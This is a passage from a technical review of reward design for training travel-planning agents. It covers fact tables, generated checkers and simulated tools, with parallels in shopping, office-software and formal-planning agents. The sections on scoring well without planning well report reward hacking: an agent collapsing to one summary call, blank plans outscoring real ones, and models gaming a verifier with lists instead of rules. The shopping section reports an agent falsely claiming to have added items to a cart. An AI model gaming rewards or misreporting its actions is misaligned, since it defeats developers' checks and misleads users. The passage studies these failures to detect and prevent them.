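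A contract doesn't guarantee correct fares either. Google accepts Google Flights partners whose prices are wrong up to 10% of the time. If errors were independent, a 10% error rate would put at least one wrong fare in 19% of plans with two separately priced flights.

These restrictions may explain why so much work with real travel data comes from companies that already have it. Ning and colleagues used DiDi's travel and map services, and Qu and colleagues work at Trip.com. Researchers at Amap, Alibaba's map company, helped build VeriTrip, a benchmark made from web pages. A university group can more easily use an altered public dataset, as TravelPlanner does, or an invented one, as TREK does.

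### Closures and new connectors

Small developers' access to travel APIs narrowed in 2026. Amadeus, which supplies booking technology to much of the travel industry, closed the portal where developers could sign up for its APIs without a sales contract. PhocusWire, a travel-industry news site, reported that Amadeus would disable portal users' API keys on 17 July, and Amadeus archived its public code libraries for the service that day. Amadeus still offers its enterprise APIs and directs start-ups to its investment and partner programmes. The *Open API Hub Decommissioning Notice* from IATA, the airline association, gives 17 June as the closing date for IATA's collection of APIs.

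New providers have tried to fill the gap. Ignav's *Amadeus Self-Service Shutdown (July 2026)* offers former Amadeus users live fares and an instant API key. Ignav's *Skyscanner API Alternative* promises no required booking ratio and no restrictions on using the data. These terms would suit training, but they are a vendor's marketing claims, and a developer should confirm that the fare suppliers have granted the same rights.

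PhocusWire reported that weeks after the closure, Amadeus announced work with Anthropic on a toolkit for AI coding tools and a plugin that gives travel sellers access to selected Amadeus applications. Fewer developers could get access to Amadeus, but those who had it could connect an agent more easily.

The same distinction applies to the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. It gives services a common way to describe their tools, so that any compatible agent can call them without a separate connector for each service. The service's owner still decides who gets a key and what they may do with the results. Shopping protocols, such as OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, standardize how agents buy from merchants. They could widen access if they lead merchants to publish prices and stock levels that previously appeared only on web pages. But merchants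 would publish this data to make sales, and may object, as airlines do, to thousands of queries from an agent that never buys.

### Building a fact table from web pages

When only web pages contain the facts, developers can build the structured source themselves. Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) did this for 15 cities in China and the United States in *VeriTrip*. They collected 8,210 documents from booking sites, official pages and forums, and kept them as a fixed set. The agent searches these documents, some of which contain outdated or false information, and must also match a photo to a place.

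The fact table comes mostly from the same documents, and the agent never sees it. Qwen3-Max, a language model, extracted each fact into a typed field, such as a train's number or departure time. People then checked every entry against the original page. The table has 57,773 transport entries, 3,613 places to stay and 1,056 attractions, along with restaurants and other places.

Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet extract the same fields from 1,000 documents, and at least 96.8% of the extracted numbers matched the table. If a developer skipped the human check and 3.2% of the records were wrong, about 39% of plans with 15 facts would rely on at least one wrong record, assuming independent errors. Checking the transport, lodging and attraction entries at ten seconds each would take about 173 hours. A developer could practically do that once for a frozen database, but not every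 day for changing fares.

The agent submits its plan as three tables, for transport, lodging and daily activities. Code compares each cell with the fact table. Numbers and times must match exactly, and names must match closely. The plan's factual reliability is the share of cells that are correct. The results table covers five of the eleven models tested, on the easiest and hardest thirds of the 228 requests.

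| Model | Correct cells, simple (%) | Correct cells, complex (%) | Tool calls per complex request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62.8 | 68.6 | 37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.8 | 65.9 | 8 |
| o3 | 46.8 | 53.4 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 48.2 | 51.4 | 11 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 41.3 | 45.6 | 29 |

The best model got nearly a third of the cells wrong. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. Common errors included wrong train numbers, flight numbers and departure times. In one case, an agent found a high-speed train for a different date and put it in the plan without searching again. When a first search failed, agents often relied on memory.

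Xu and colleagues conclude that more searching leads to more reliable facts. The comparison between models only weakly supports this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second with only eight tool calls, and across all eleven models the correlation between tool calls and correct cells on complex requests is about 0.18. Copying facts accurately from a page may matter more.

VeriTrip does not check restaurant facts in the plans, because restaurant data were too scattered across web pages. Xu and colleagues took the data from Amap and SerpApi instead. The budget check they outline adds up transport, hotels and tickets but leaves out meals. It also accepts totals up to 50% over budget, while their list of constraints gives a tolerance of 10%. For the 1,800-dollar Charlotte trip, the limit would be 2,700 dollars with the first tolerance and 1,980 with the second.

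The 15 cities are popular destinations with plenty of web pages, and Xu and colleagues note that rural areas would be harder. They also limit their conclusions to frozen data, since the benchmark can't test changing prices or sold-out tickets. They used the fact table to evaluate agents, not to train them.

### Generating the checking code

VeriTrip supplies facts but still needs handwritten checks. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) generates checks from examples of a model's outputs labeled, for example, "correct" or "incorrect". A language model drafts several small sets of Python functions. The system runs them on the examples and shows the language model which outputs they wrongly accepted or rejected, so that it can revise the code. After 20 rounds, the system keeps the set of one to six functions that best reproduces the labels.

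The table gives F1 scores on ComplexFuncBench, which tests sequences of function calls. The last column gives the scores for the finished checks on outputs from a different model.

| Model writing the checks | First draft | After revision | Outputs from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6 | 96.4 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.1 | 85.1 | 49.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.7 | 54.0 | 49.7 |

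The scores after revision are probably too high, because they come from the same examples that guided the revisions. GPT-5.4's revised checks did no better than its first draft on the other model's outputs. This matters for training, where the agent's outputs keep changing and could drift away from those examples.

The generated code also can't look anything up, because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka prohibit network and file access. It could include the rule that a flight must land after it takes off, but it couldn't find out the flight's price. A developer could pass in tool records as inputs, but a separate language model fills in the inputs and could misread a fare before the code compares it.

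The labels matter even more, because if an LLM judge without tools had labelled the examples, the search would favour code that reproduces the judge's guesses. That code would look like an exact check but would contain the judge's systematic errors.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest using the checks as rewards in GRPO but have not tested this. When they gave GPT-4.1 the checks as tools for reviewing its own drafts, its accuracy rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on IFBench, a test of following instructions, but only from 61.7% to 63.3% on ComplexFuncBench.

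### Tools that a language model writes or simulates

Developers can also avoid missing data by inventing the world in which the agent plans. A language model can help write each tool as an ordinary program with a stored database of fictional fares. The reward function can then check plans exactly against the stored data, as it does with TravelPlanner's database.

Alternatively, a language model can simulate the tool by making up a response to each call. This takes less work to set up, but two rollouts for the same trip might get different fares for the same flight. As with live prices, the software should save the first response and reuse it for every rollout in the group.

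Saving a simulator's responses keeps them consistent but doesn't make them true. If the simulator answers questions about real museums from memory, it makes the same kinds of errors as a judge without tools, and those errors affect both the agent's plan and the reward.

A simulator also has to behave like the real service, which sometimes returns no results, rejects a badly formatted date or times out. There is little direct evidence on how faithfully simulators reproduce travel services, and Zhang and colleagues report overfitting to a frozen simulator, which is a reason for caution. Developers can measure faithfulness by sending the same few hundred queries to the simulator and the real service and comparing the values and the rates of errors and empty results.

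The substitutes bring language-model estimates back to different degrees:

| Substitute | What the language model contributes |
|---|---|
| Fact table from web pages | Extracts the facts, which people then check |
| Generated checking code | Writes the rules and fills in their inputs |
| Tools written as programs | May invent the data, which then stay fixed |
| Tools simulated call by call | Makes up every value the agent receives |

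### What happens when only some facts count

Even with these substitutes, the reward will usually cover only part of a plan. Two itineraries that differ only in a 90-minute queue earn the same reward if no check covers queues. Training then favours the facts that the reward covers.

Suppose a plan for a day in Charlotte depends on ten facts. The checker has records for five of them, such as fares and opening hours. The other five, such as queues and step-free entrances, appear only on web pages, which the agent can read but the checker can't. The agent has time for six lookups. It gets a fact right 95% of the time if it looks it up and 60% of the time if it guesses. The reward is the share of the five checkable facts that are right.

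| Lookups of checkable facts | Lookups of other facts | Average reward | Other facts right (%) | All facts right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.81 | 81 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.95 | 67 | 81 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.95 | 60 | 77.5 |

Training moves the agent from three checkable lookups to five because this raises the reward from 0.81 to 0.95. Overall accuracy stays at 81%, since the agent has only shifted lookups from one kind of fact to the other. The sixth lookup now adds nothing to the reward, so even a small penalty for long rollouts would teach the agent to drop it. The plans would then be less accurate than before training, despite the higher reward.

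An agent trained on VeriTrip's score could learn something similar about restaurants. Inventing a menu price would not lower its score, because no fact check covers restaurants and the outlined budget check ignores meals.

A developer can check facts that appear only on web pages by saving the pages the agent read and having a language model compare the plan with the relevant passage, as SAURON does with its evidence. The model could still misread the passage, but it wouldn't have to guess from memory.

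If nobody has recorded a fact, the plan can mark it as unconfirmed, for example by telling the traveller to phone the hotel about the bathroom door. Code can reward this warning when the source has no record of the fact, but it should give no credit when a record exists. Otherwise, the agent could avoid every lookup by marking everything as unconfirmed.

Developers can also measure the effect by having people check the facts that no API supplies in a small sample of plans before and after training. In the Charlotte example, they would find that accuracy on those facts had fallen from 81% to 60%.

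## How agents score well without planning well

Even when the checker has every fact it needs, an agent can earn a high reward without planning well if the rules leave a gap. Checking with code avoids the guesses a judge would make, but code applies each rule exactly as written, so a plan that satisfies the wording without helping the traveller passes every time.

### The TravelPlanner collapse

Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in an appendix to *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with TravelPlanner's original reward structure, and its reward rose steadily. When they read the outputs, they found practically the same response to every request. The agent passed a short summary of the request to the tool that ends the conversation, without searching for anything or writing an itinerary.

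They conclude that the agent had learned that this call reliably earns a high reward. Almost all of its score came from the "easy" constraints. As they describe it, the original structure checks hard constraints only after a plan has satisfied every easy one. This is stricter than the gate Bui and colleagues describe, which depends on only two of the easy checks. In the repaired version, a plan needs to satisfy only the matching easy constraint before a hard one is checked. For example, once the agent has booked a valid restaurant, the code checks whether the restaurant meets the traveller's dietary needs.

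Easy constraints can dominate a reward so much that a blank plan outscores a real attempt. If read literally, six of TravelPlanner's eight commonsense rules hold for a plan with no entries. It names nothing outside the database, places no activity in the wrong city, repeats no restaurant or attraction, mixes no conflicting transport and breaks no minimum stay. Suppose the reward adds the share of commonsense rules passed to the share of hard constraints met. The blank plan scores 6/8, or 0.75. A real first attempt that passes five commonsense rules and meets three of the five hard constraints scores only 5/8, or 0.625, because the hard constraints don't count yet. Once they count, it can score up to 5/8 + 3/5, or 1.225.

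The repair could also help the blank plan, which costs nothing and includes no flights. The plan would earn 1.15 if it got credit for meeting the budget and a "no flights" rule, so blank entries have to fail the matching easy checks.

GRPO can't correct such a collapse by itself, because a group of identical responses produces no update. Testing the agent on new requests with the same reward wouldn't reveal the problem either, since the response scores equally well on any request.

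The original order allowed hard constraints to count only when a plan had no missing or invented details. *ATLAS* (2025), which also uses TravelPlanner, explains that checking them is not meaningful otherwise. The repair can reward a plan for its cuisine even if its hotel doesn't exist. That does little harm, but the budget depends on every entry, so the budget check should still wait until the whole plan is complete and real.

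Zhu and colleagues used a dense reward on TravelPlanner and did not report this collapse. Their format gate probably helped prevent it, since the collapsed agent's output would have been given no reward.

### Gaps in the rules and the cost of closing them

The usual fix for blank entries is a completeness check that requires an entry for every meal, night and journey. TravelPlanner has one, and according to *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts*, plans fail it when they leave meals blank on the return day. But a traveller whose flight leaves Charlotte at 9 am needs no dinner there that day. The check could skip meals that fall outside the stay, but the agent might then choose early flights home to have fewer meals to plan.

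An agent can also stay within a limit by leaving things out. TravelPlanner's cost formula counts breakfast, lunch and lodging only if the plan includes them. The weekend plan that ran 50 dollars over budget would pass if the agent dropped a 50-dollar lunch, although the travellers would still need to eat. A checker can prevent this by testing completeness before the budget, or by charging a typical price for each missing meal. Using a typical price makes the reward depend on a guess again, and could fail plans for travellers who intend to eat with friends. Xu and colleagues also require a minimum number of activities, which stops an agent from leaving days empty but penalizes a plan for someone who wants a quiet day.

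If the reward counts correct facts, an agent can raise it by adding useless ones, such as the opening hours of museums that the traveller won't visit. Zhang and colleagues' survey of reinforcement learning operations cites a related result by Sun and Kazakov on agents that answer questions from a knowledge graph. Rewarding answers for including retrieved items let the agent score well by making one search, copying an item and stopping. The fix is to score only what the request requires, so that extra facts add nothing. Someone then has to define those requirements, and the request may be a poor guide to them. *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026) reports that human travel agents question unrealistic requests, while AI tools rarely do. The tools' plans matched the stated preferences but could be impractical.

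A parser may also skip entries it can't read. The checker never tests these entries, so a wrong fare in an unusual notation goes unnoticed. Failing every plan with an unreadable entry prevents this, but it also rejects good plans with small formatting mistakes. It can make the start of training harder too, as it may have done for the smaller Planner-R1 model under the sparse reward.

### Audits of checkers

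In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found that the evaluations in seven could pass failed work or fail successful work. In τ-bench, for example, agents handle customer service requests. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the right outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. TREK avoids this problem by requiring an explicit refusal with the right reason.

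In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the official checkers of six benchmarks on attempts they knew to be right or wrong. They made many of the wrong attempts by removing one step from a correct solution or slightly changing one value.

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Tasks with a confirmed defect | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 146 | 57 | Accepts a near miss, or doing nothing passes the database check |
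| DeepSWE (software changes) | 106 | 36 | Accepts an incomplete change |
| Agents' Last Exam (data analysis and other computer work) | 82 | 27 | Accepts a wrong result or rejects a right one |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 39 | 3 | Accepts a faulty output |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 33 | 6 | Accepts a faulty output |
| MCP-Atlas (tool use, scored by an LLM judge) | 500 | 72 | Changes its verdict on identical input |

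The first five benchmarks use code, and in the first three, about a third or more of the tasks had a defect. An agent that did nothing still got full marks on 23 tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. On another 33 tasks, the checker caught only 53% of near misses on average. One evaluator in Agents' Last Exam compared only totals, so it gave full marks even when every transaction was assigned to an unknown customer.

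These figures count tasks with a gap, whether or not an agent used it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors. One of them measured how often 13 frontier models exploited scripts that grade tool use, and found rates from 0% to 22.3%.

Other audits mostly found that checkers were too strict or made few errors. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in its own suite of software tasks. Of these, 24 caused correct work to be rejected and two allowed incorrect work to pass. The researchers had initially blamed the model in all but one case. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a language model wrote the checkers for a mathematics task. An expert confirmed 99 of 101 accepted answers and found no sign of reward hacking. A trip is harder to check than a mathematical counterexample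 because it has to meet many requirements, some of which the checker's author can forget.

### Ways to find the gaps

Besides plans with known faults, developers can also test a checker on a blank plan, valid plans that differ from the reference, and plans with unrequested additions. Abrich (2026) tested such additions in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, an audit of two benchmarks for office and everyday software. AppWorld's checkers rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work but passed six runs that repeated an action, such as sending the same payment request twice. Adding one rule per task type to count new records made the checkers reject all six and still accept the correct runs. A travel-planning agent could similarly book two hotels for the same night, which GroupTravelBench catches by requiring exactly one.

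During training, a second check that never affects the reward can show whether the agent is really improving. If the reward rises and the second score doesn't, the agent may have found a gap in the reward check. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) used a separate check like this to audit artificial websites for training agents. Its internal checker marked some tasks as feasible that both a separate program and a human reviewer judged impossible. Such tasks made up 12.4% before the system repaired the websites and 2.3% afterwards. A developer who adds the second check to the reward needs a new separate check, because the agent can then learn to exploit both of the original ones.

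Checking an answer again on a logically equivalent version of the task can reveal shortcuts without a second checker. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models for a rule that explains why some trains go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". The checker tested only whether the answer labelled the given trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains also passed. The researchers then renamed the trains and checked the same answer again, which only a real rule would pass. GPT-5-mini gave no such lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

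They also trained two copies of a model, one with rewards from the original checker and one with rewards from the renamed tasks. The gap between the reward and the score on renamed tasks kept growing for the first copy but stayed near zero for the second. The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle, and the method needs a change for travel. An itinerary names its hotels, so even a good one would fail after a renaming. Developers would have to run the agent again on the renamed database, which doubles the computing the test requires. A test that needs less computing changes the request, for instance by halving the budget, and checks whether the plan changes too. The collapsed TravelPlanner agent would have failed this test.

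By reading outputs, as Penaloza and colleagues did, people can find gaps that nobody thought to test for. If 10% of high-scoring plans used a shortcut, a random sample of 30 would include at least one example 96% of the time, but if only 1% used it, that falls to 26%. Because random samples can miss rare shortcuts, it makes sense to read the highest-scoring plans and any that look unusually short or alike. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) uses language models to judge, from the full transcript and policy, whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault in failed runs. Applying the same procedure to successful runs could help reviewers decide which plans to read.

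Careful review is slow, and reviewers make mistakes too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined all 2,821 programs in one group that had passed weak tests but failed stricter ones. It first judged 68.84% of them to be truly wrong, but lowered the figure to 47.57% as it corrected its criteria, partly because some of the stricter tests were faulty.

### Whether rules resist hacking better than judges

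Research that Gupta and Joshi review gives some support to Qu and colleagues' decision to train on rules alone. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, while an LLM judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. Agents also find a judge's weak points during training. With one judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

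Code is also more consistent than a model judge. The MCP-Atlas judge is supposed to accept numbers up to 5% off, but it rejected values that were 4% off on 100 of 500 tasks and accepted values that were 6% off on 40. A line of code would get all of these right. Gaps in code are also easier to fix permanently, as the counting rule in AppWorld shows, whereas when researchers retrained judges to resist known tricks, newly found tricks still worked 8.75% to 31% of the time.

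The mathematics checker is safe mainly because it directly tests what matters, whether the answer is right. Helff and colleagues' checker was also exact code, but the model learned to exploit it because correct labels were only a stand-in for a real rule. Many travel rules are also stand-ins. A fare check tests the fare itself, but a rule that each day must have 4 to 10 hours of activities only approximates a comfortable pace.

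The consistency of code can make a gap in its checks worse. In an arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model learned to exploit a flaw that always earned a reward, but not one that earned it only half the time. An agent can usually exploit a gap in code every time, so the rewards clearly reinforce the exploit once the agent finds it.

The evidence therefore favours using code to check facts that have a record, but not to check every rule that a developer can write as code. It is still uncertain how far this holds for planning agents, because Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checkers for agents. The TravelPlanner collapse is useful evidence, but it comes from one small model, with no judge for comparison.

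## The same method in shopping, office software and formal planning

Airlines, hotels and map companies each hold some of the records for a trip, and some travel facts have no record. Other planning tasks have more complete records. A shop's catalogue lists the price and stock of everything it sells, office software stores every task and page that an agent can change, and a formal planning problem defines every object and action in advance.

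### Checking a shop assistant's claims

*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) tests eight open-weight models as shop assistants, without training them. A language model plays a customer who has a hidden list of products and quantities and mentions them on a fixed schedule. The agent searches a catalogue of 10,000 products and fills the cart.

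Afterwards, a language model extracts each concrete claim from the agent's replies and sorts it into one of three types:

- **Action**, such as having added a cap to the cart. Code looks for a matching call in the tool log.
- **Numeric**, such as a price or a total. Code checks it against the catalogue's prices and stock and against the cart, which it reconstructs by replaying the tool results.
- **Attribute**, such as a texture or material. An LLM judge compares it with the product's catalogue entry.

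If *V* is the set of claims that can be checked and *B* the set of those that fail, the score is

$$H = 1 - \frac{|B|}{|V|}$$

In one conversation, the customer asked for black licorice and GPT-OSS recommended twists that it called slightly crunchy, although the catalogue describes them as chewy. The customer chose another product and the final cart was correct, so a check of the cart alone would have missed the error. In another, Qwen3 30B told the customer that it had added a cap and a beanie when it had not yet made any call to add them.

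The table shows results for five of the eight agents. The last three columns give the average share of claims of each type that were wrong.

| Agent | Cart exactly right (%) | Action (%) | Numeric (%) | Attribute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B | 57 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 54 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 23.6 |
| Gemma4 31B | 51 | 7.6 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 49 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 30 | 15.8 | 2.9 | 25.2 |

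All eight agents rarely got numbers wrong. GPT-OSS got almost a quarter of its product descriptions wrong, yet it filled the cart correctly more often than most of the others.

The attribute figures are the least certain because they depend on the judge. When Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde rescored 279 conversations with GPT-5.4 instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average *H* fell from 0.90 to 0.85, so the share of failed claims rose by about half. They did not compare either judge's scores with human labels.

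*H* would need changes before it could serve as a reward. An agent with one false claim in four scores 0.75, but it could reach 0.9 by adding six correct prices the customer didn't ask for. The simulated customer and the judge also cost $0.59 per conversation, or about $2,400 for the 4,000 rollouts in one DeepTravel epoch. Code can check the final cart almost for free, but only because the simulated customer wants one particular cart, while a real shopper might be happy with any of several.

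### Training shopping agents

*E-GenRM* (2026) argues that rewards are less tractable in shopping than in mathematics and programming, because what users want keeps changing and evidence about products takes many forms. It therefore trains a reward model and checks its factual claims against the evidence the model was given.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ShopSimulator*, avoid the problem by giving each request exactly one right answer. They work at Alibaba and used a snapshot of its shopping site Taobao from June 2025. For each product, annotators wrote a request and confirmed that no similar product fully satisfied it. Code can then compare the product the agent buys with the target, using two alternative rewards:

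$$R_{\text{loose}} = r_{\text{cat}}\,\frac{m_a + m_o + b}{n_a + n_o + 1} \qquad R_{\text{strict}} = r_{\text{cat}}\,\frac{m_a}{n_a}\,\frac{m_o}{n_o}\,b$$

Here *r_cat* measures how well the category matches, *m_a* of the *n_a* requested attributes match, and *m_o* of the *n_o* options, such as colour and size, match. The price term *b* is 1 if the price is within budget and 0 otherwise. If the agent buys a product in the right category and within budget that matches three of four attributes and one of two options, the loose reward is 0.71 and the strict reward is 0.375. If the same product is over budget, the rewards fall to 0.57 and 0.

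The table shows how often Qwen3-8B bought exactly the right product. In the conversation settings the agent has to ask for details, and in the profile settings it also receives information about the shopper.

| Training | Full request (%) | Conversation (%) | Full request and profile (%) | Conversation and profile (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 6.5 | 17.2 | 13.6 |
| GRPO, loose reward | 28.1 | 18.6 | 33.0 | 28.4 |
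| GRPO, strict reward | 30.2 | 22.3 | 38.4 | 28.3 |
| Copying GPT-4.1's successful rollouts | 32.5 | 29.3 | 31.0 | 30.5 |
| Copying, then GRPO with strict reward | 38.9 | 35.5 | 57.3 | 34.4 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the strict reward is consistently better, but it gives a higher success rate in only three of the four settings. The result is compatible with Planner-R1, whose 8B model needed a dense reward, because the strict reward here still gives partial credit for attributes and options.

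*RealWorldShop* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a study at the online retailer JD.com, used a reward that adds points for completing the task, agreeing with the catalogue, meeting constraints and using tools correctly, and subtracts points for faults such as unsupported product claims. Fine-tuning and GRPO together raised the share of conversations that a GPT-5.5 judge rated successful from 55% to 65%. Adding control software to the untrained model instead raised it to 71%, and combining the software with training raised it to 82%. The software removes or rewords product claims that the latest catalogue records don't support, but it also tracks the shopper's changing needs, so the gain doesn't come from fact-checking alone.

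Richer records let code check more than single prices. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents on 291 requests for several products at once, with coupons, delivery fees and a budget. Code recomputes the cost of any basket and tests whether the agent used the best legal combination of coupons. Each task has five or six coupons, so there are at most 64 combinations to compare. GPT-5.5 found the best one on 94.2% of tasks with its thinking mode on and 39.2% with it off. LLM judges assess whether the products suit the request. With thinking on, GPT-5.5 passed every code check and every judge on 61.2% of tasks.

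### Rewards from calls to Jira and Confluence

Vissa, Mane and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, trained small models to use two Atlassian products, the task tracker Jira and the wiki Confluence. They wrote five simple environments that imitate the products' APIs, using the same argument formats but storing only a few tasks and pages. A program computes the reward from the agent's tool calls, without a live API, an LLM judge or human labels.

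One request asks for a sub-task called "Write Release Notes" under task ABC-123, assigned to admin123, and for a Confluence page in a given place. The agent should read the parent task and the parent page, then create one item under each. The reward for requests of this kind is the sum of these parts, limited to between 0 and 1:

| Part of the reward | Value |
|---|---|
| Each of nine arguments that is correct | +0.10 |
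| Reading before creating, and checking afterwards | up to +0.30 |
| Completing both items | +0.15 |
| Each missing or invalid item | −0.25 |
| Each duplicate item or invented tool | −0.15 |
| Each call beyond six | −0.05 |

In one rollout early in training, the agent read the parent task and page, then stopped and earned a reward of 0. In another, it sent the parent task as plain text instead of in the nested field that Jira requires, retried several times and earned 0.52. After training, it made the four necessary calls and earned 1.00.

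| Task | Untrained Qwen3.5-4B | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create a Confluence page | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Label a Confluence page | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Create a Jira sub-task | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Create a sub-task and a page | 0.92 | 1.00 |

These scores show that the models learned the training requests, but not that they learned to use the software in general. Each task has only 6 to 12 requests, and Vissa and colleagues did not test the models on new ones.

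An imperfect rollout can also score 1.00. The positive parts of the reward for a combined request add up to 1.35, so an agent can lose 0.35 and still get full marks. It could give the sub-task the wrong title and the wrong assignee, as long as the checker still counted the call as valid. The reward in the fifth environment, where the agent changes a ticket's status, had a worse flaw. It gave 0.25 for every call up to a total of 1, and one rollout changed a ticket's status nine times and still earned full marks. The untrained 4B model already scored 1.00 there, so Vissa and colleagues leave this environment out of their main results.

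They tuned each reward by hand and doubt that this would work for hundreds of API functions. A program could derive many of the argument checks from the API's published list of required fields. They also have not yet tested the agents on the live products, where calls can run into rate limits, missing permissions and outdated data.

### Correct calls and true facts

The Atlassian checker needs no outside source of facts, because the request supplies the right arguments. It tests whether the agent carried out an instruction, whereas a fare check tests whether something the agent wrote is true. If admin123 has left the company, assigning the sub-task to that account still earns full marks. An agent that enters an 18:00 flight in a traveller's calendar, as asked, also makes a correct tool call even if the flight leaves at 17:00.

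Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) point out in *Agent-Diff* that requiring an expected sequence of calls penalizes agents that reach the goal by another route and doesn't guarantee that the intended change happened. They built copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, and their software compares the database before and after each of 224 tasks. The agent fails if an expected change is missing or if it made a change the task doesn't account for, such as deleting an unrelated file. *ClawsBench* (2026) scores office agents in a similar way, with partial credit and penalties for unsafe changes.

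Comparing databases can miss faults that appear in the call log. For example, closing a ticket nine times may leave it in the same state as closing it once. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) checks both the database and the log, and an agent passes only if it took the required actions in the right order, produced the right final state and caused no prohibited effects.

Building a working copy of each service takes effort. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) instead uses a language model to infer the final database from the log, and an LLM judge then checks the result. This takes less work to set up, but the reward again depends on a model's guess about what the tools did.

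### Formal planning with VAL as the reward

In formal planning, a person or program writes the whole problem in a language such as PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. One file defines the possible actions, with the conditions each one requires and the changes it makes. For example, driving a truck from one depot to another requires the truck to be at the first depot and leaves it at the second. Another file gives the starting state and the goal. The validator VAL checks each action's conditions in order, applying the action's changes before moving to the next, and then checks whether the plan has reached the goal.

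Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on ten kinds of problem, called domains, using rewards based on VAL's output. A plan earns 1 if it is valid and reaches the goal, 0.1 if it runs but misses the goal, −0.1 if it contains an action whose conditions aren't met, and 0 if VAL cannot read it.

The last two values are in an odd order, because an unreadable plan scores higher than one that breaks a condition. Training used groups of three, so if two plans break a condition and the third is unreadable, the unreadable plan gets an advantage of +1.41 and the others get −0.71 each. This probably did little harm, because the model had already learned the format by training for one epoch to copy plans from a conventional planner.

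After that epoch, 51.9% of the model's plans were valid. This rose to 80.1% after half an epoch of GRPO and was 78.1% after a full epoch. The table compares this model with models trained for three epochs only to copy plans. The compact format leaves out step numbers and brackets.

| Domain | Copying, compact format (%) | Copying, then VAL rewards, compact format (%) | Copying, standard format (%) |
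|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 4 | 92 | 90 |
| Satellite | 16 | 34 | 16 |
| Parking | 62 | 14 | 56 |
| All ten training domains | 72.2 | 78.1 | 82.9 |
| Two new domains | 0 | 0 | 0 |

VAL rewards beat further copying in the same format, but copying in the standard format did best overall. It is unclear why the model did so badly on Parking. It may have succeeded there too rarely at first to learn from the rewards. However, a model that had copied standard-format plans for one epoch did even worse on Satellite, and VAL rewards later helped there. Each setting had only one run. An epoch with VAL took about five times as long as an epoch of copying. The main advantage of VAL rewards is that they require no example plans after the first epoch.

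None of the models solved any of the 500 problems from the two new domains. Their plans were well formed and mostly met the actions' conditions, but they looped or took aimless steps without reaching the goal. Training with an exact reward therefore did not give this small model a general ability to plan, although a larger model or more domains might give a different result.

### What a complete model adds

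A missing fact never forces VAL to return "could not check", because if the files don't mention a queue, the planning problem has no queue. This doesn't hold for a travel checker, since a real museum may have a queue that isn't in any record.

With a complete model, a program can also work out how good each step is. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), an action scores 1 if it is part of a best possible plan, 0.75 if it is valid but not part of any best plan, and 0.5 if the agent will have to backtrack. To score a hotel booking this way, a program would need every alternative for the rest of the trip and a precise definition of the best trip. TravelPlanner comes close to a complete model because, under its rules, nothing exists outside a fixed database, which is also why constraint solvers do well on it.

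Someone still has to write the planning model that the solver uses. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) has a language model write the PDDL files from a plain-language description and bases the reward on the solver's result. The solver can confirm that the files have a solution, but that result doesn't show on its own that they match the description. For example, files that left out the traveller's budget would be easier to solve. Faulty translations also caused the failures in TripScore's solver experiment.

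### Ownership, change and unchecked facts

| | Who owns the records | How fast they change | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Airlines, hotels and map companies | Fares within hours, opening hours a few times a year | Queues, detailed accessibility, whether the trip is enjoyable |
| Shopping | The shop | Prices and stock at any time | Whether the product matches its description, how well it suits the buyer |
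| Office software | The user's organization, often on a vendor's servers | With every edit, including the agent's own | Whether the text is true or useful, whether the instruction made sense |
| Formal planning | Whoever wrote the model | Only when someone edits the files | Whether the model matches the real world |

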